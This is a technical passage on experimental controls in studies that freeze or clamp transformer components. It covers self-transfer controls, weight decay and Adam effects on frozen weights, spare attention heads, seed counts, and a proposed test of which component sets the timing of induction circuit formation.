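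$$\underbrace{\text{B} - \text{transfer}}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(\text{B} - \text{self-transfer})}_{\text{broken co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{(\text{self-transfer} - \text{transfer})}_{\text{poor transfer}}$$

The original B network had an accuracy of 62.5%. The control matched it with one or two frozen layers, did clearly worse with four or five, and had nearly recovered with six or seven. Training had fitted the middle layers to each other, and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that fit (co-adaptation) alone. Breaking it caused most of the loss when the researchers transferred three, four or five layers from A. With six or seven layers, most of the loss came from the layers being too specialised to A. Without the control, both losses would have looked like evidence of specialisation.

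When the copied layers were free to train, the self-transfer control regained the original accuracy. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) treats this as a check on the procedure, since a network that retrains on the donor's own task should return to the donor's performance. The control also tests whether extra training time explains the gains from transfer. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained fully on B beat the ordinary B network by 1.6% on average. The self-transfer networks also went through two rounds of training but didn't improve in the same way.

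In the induction experiments of Singh and colleagues, all the networks learned the same task. The slower pair of runs, which put a first layer from one seed under a second layer with starting values from another, is the closest match to the self-transfer control, because Yosinski and colleagues also gave the upper layers new random values. Yosinski and colleagues had no equivalent of the fast run, in which the second layer restarted from the values it had when the first layer began training. Ideally, a transplant from a different task would be compared with both controls, one with new starting values above the copied layers and one with the original starting values.

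### Fewer trainable weights and unsuitable learning rates

Freezing a component leaves fewer weights to train. The network may do worse for that reason alone, which makes the component look more important than it is. The obvious control is an ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights, but it will have a different width. On the needle-in-a-haystack task, the random transformer of Zhong and Andreas trained 626,688 weights at width 1024. A fully trained two-layer network of width $d$ has about $24d^2$ weights in its layers and $612d$ in its tables, so an equal count requires

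$$24d^2 + 612d = 626{,}688, \qquad d \approx 149$$

A network of width 149 has far fewer directions in which to keep tokens apart, so a study needs two controls, one matched for the number of trainable weights and one for width. *Borrowed Geometry* includes comparisons of this kind. Its frozen random transformer had a higher loss on copying and addition than an LSTM with the same number of parameters as the main model, and a higher loss on copying than a trained transformer of matched capacity.

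The same reasoning applies when an experimenter removes part of the training signal, so Şahin and colleagues compared Hapax with a model trained with random positions excluded. After 5,000 steps, validation loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the model with random exclusions and 3.76 for Hapax.

A learning rate chosen for the full model may not suit a partly frozen one. Usually this makes the frozen network look worse, but poorly chosen learning rates can also make it look better. Lu and colleagues had claimed that mostly frozen, pretrained language models matched or outperformed fully trained networks on other kinds of data. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced this result to untuned learning rates. With tuned rates, the pretrained models did at least as well as networks trained from scratch only when the whole model was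 trained.

The control is to tune each variant separately with equal effort. Dong and colleagues did this when they compared retrieval accuracy at different numbers of pairs, but not in the memorisation experiment, so the retrieval comparison is fairer.

Tuning the learning rate for each variant also makes it harder to compare how long a circuit takes to form, because a higher rate usually shortens that time by itself. For questions about timing, it is better to use the same base rate in every variant, then repeat the whole comparison at two or three base rates.

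### What the optimiser can do to a frozen component

Weights that an experimenter believes to be frozen can still shrink. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, the optimiser skips a weight that has no gradient, but it still applies weight decay to a weight whose gradient the program has set to zero. With a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, AdamW leaves such a weight at

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_0$$

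after $t$ steps. For $\eta=10^{-3}$, $\lambda=0.1$ and 10,000 steps, this is 37% of the starting value. If the query and key weights both shrink this much, the attention scores fall to about 14% of their original size and the attention becomes nearly uniform. The experiment then tests something close to no attention pattern at all, which usually makes the query and key weights look more necessary than they are. With the much weaker decay of $10^{-3}$ that Zhong and Andreas used, the weights would shrink by only 1%.

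Yosinski and colleagues switched off weight decay for their frozen layers. The simplest safeguard is to leave frozen weights out of the optimiser and check that they have not changed by the end of the run.

Adam can cause another problem when a frozen component starts to learn again. For each weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and it moves the weight by $\eta\,m/\sqrt{v}$. With common settings, which Singh and colleagues also used, $m$ keeps 90% of its value at each step and $v$ keeps 99.9%. If a program has set the gradients to zero for, say, 10,000 steps, both averages are almost zero when the component thaws. Suppose it then receives a steady gradient. After $k$ steps, the size of its update is

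$$\eta\,\frac{1-0.9^k}{\sqrt{1-0.999^k}}$$

This peaks at about $6.6\,\eta$ after 12 steps, because $v$ builds up much more slowly than $m$. The thawed component briefly learns more than six times as fast as normal, which may be mistaken for evidence that it couldn't learn until the rest of the network had developed. A fresh Adam state corrects for the slow build-up, so repeating the run with one would reveal the problem. Resetting the optimiser state can matter a great deal, since training in the Hapax reset experiment stalled only when the reset included that state.

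Adam can also cancel an intervention. Suppose an experimenter tries to slow a component down by multiplying its gradients by 0.1. Once the running averages have adjusted, the update is

$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,m}{\sqrt{0.01\,v}} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

which is the same as before. The component would seem to have no influence on timing, when in fact its speed had hardly changed. The experimenter should change the learning rate instead of the gradient, and record how far the weights actually move.

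### Artificial activations, spare heads and too few seeds

A clamp can put a network into a state that training would never produce, for example by putting all of a head's attention on one position, which a softmax never does exactly. This can help or hinder learning. Among the first-layer clamps that Singh and colleagues tried, one made the task slightly easier, while clamping all eight heads slowed learning.

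One check is to weaken the clamp. If putting 80% or 95% of the attention on the right position has nearly the same effect as putting all of it there, the result probably doesn't depend on an impossible attention value. Another check is to use an equally artificial clamp that shouldn't help, such as making a first-layer head always attend two positions back. If this also changes when the circuit forms, some of the original effect may come from the clamping itself.

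When a network has spare heads, removing a component usually doesn't reveal its role, because other heads take over its work. The trained network of Singh and colleagues performed about as well with its strongest induction head removed as it did with every other second-layer head removed. Either test alone would make the removed heads look unimportant. To control for this during training, researchers can leave only one head active and then repeat the experiment with all of them.

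The route to the output can also change during training. By the end, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, the same path had helped reduce the loss, which a test on the finished network alone would miss.

With few seeds, chance can appear to produce an effect or can hide a real one. It helps to compare runs in pairs that share their starting weights and data order. If a change has no effect, five pairs will still all differ in the same direction about 6% of the time, while eight pairs will do so less than 1% of the time. In *Borrowed Geometry*, two runs of the random control on addition had losses of 0.380 and 0.379, but such close agreement between two runs doesn't show how much other seeds would vary.

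Averages can also hide failed runs. The median accuracy over ten runs can be 100% even if four of them failed, although Zhong and Andreas report that their random transformers succeeded consistently. Runs with different seeds may even form different circuits, as in the three-layer networks of *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Averaging such runs could mix the timing of three circuits, so the experimenter should first identify which circuit each run formed.

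### Testing whether one component sets the timing

Suppose someone claims that component X sets the time at which circuit Y forms. "Sets" needs a definition, because several components can each cause most of the delay in the sense that a clamp measures. Learning rates give a more useful one. Let $T$ be the time until the circuit forms, and let $\eta_X$ be the learning rate of X. The share of the timing that belongs to X is

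$$S_X = -\frac{\partial \log T}{\partial \log \eta_X} \approx \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{T(\text{X at half rate})}{T(\text{X at double rate})}$$

If the steps are small, doubling every learning rate halves $T$. The shares of all the components then add up to 1, as long as every trainable weight belongs to exactly one component. X sets the timing if its share is close to 1.

The small transformer of Singh and colleagues makes a good worked example, with matching as X and the induction circuit as Y. The test could go as follows:

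1. Choose a measure of formation that works in every run. A common choice is induction strength, the attention that a head gives to the correct label minus the attention it gives to the wrong one. But the match clamp fixes this at its maximum from the first step. Accuracy on unseen characters is safer. The circuit could count as formed at 75%, halfway between the plateau and a perfect score.
2. Train at least eight ordinary networks. Set a time limit well beyond the slowest, and count any later run that doesn't finish as slower than the limit instead of dropping it.
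3. Halve and double the learning rate of the matching weights, then do the same for the copying weights. Double every rate in a separate run.
4. Clamp the match so that only copying has to be learned, then clamp the copy so that only matching has to be learned.
5. Add the controls: a useless clamp, a single active head, a second base learning rate, and a check that the same circuit formed each time.

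The table gives hypothetical results, in training steps, for three explanations of the delay. The first two assume that the network learns matching and copying one after the other, with one taking 8,000 steps and the other 2,000. The third uses the two-factor model from the section on mathematical models, with both factors starting at 0.1 and the times scaled so that ordinary training takes 10,000 steps.

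| Run (hypothetical) | Matching is slow | Copying is slow | Each delays the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Matching at double rate | 6,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Matching at half rate | 18,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 |
| Copying at double rate | 9,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Copying at half rate | 12,000 | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| Everything at double rate | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
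| Match clamped | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,600 |
| Copy clamped | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Useless clamp on one first-layer head | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Clamping the match alone would be a poor test of the claim. The expected result is 2,000 steps if matching is slow and 2,600 if the two parts delay each other, and variation between seeds could easily hide that difference. Clamping the copy distinguishes these explanations much better, because the expected results are 8,000 and 2,600 steps respectively. The learning rates also distinguish them, since the share of matching under the formula above is about 0.8 in the first column, 0.2 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

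Singh and colleagues ran both clamps with one second-layer head active, and each clamp greatly shortened the plateau. This result is closest to the third column and counts against the claim that matching alone sets the timing. They trained every component at the same constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so they didn't run the learning-rate tests.

Those tests would need some care, because no division of the weights corresponds exactly to matching and copying. The first layer contains previous-token heads, which matching needs, but it also contains heads that prepare the labels for copying. It would be better to measure separate shares for four groups of weights: the first layer, the second layer's query and key weights, the second layer's value and output weights, and the embeddings together with the output layer. If those shares don't add up to about 1, the steps may be too large, or some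 weights may not be learning at the rates the experimenter intended.
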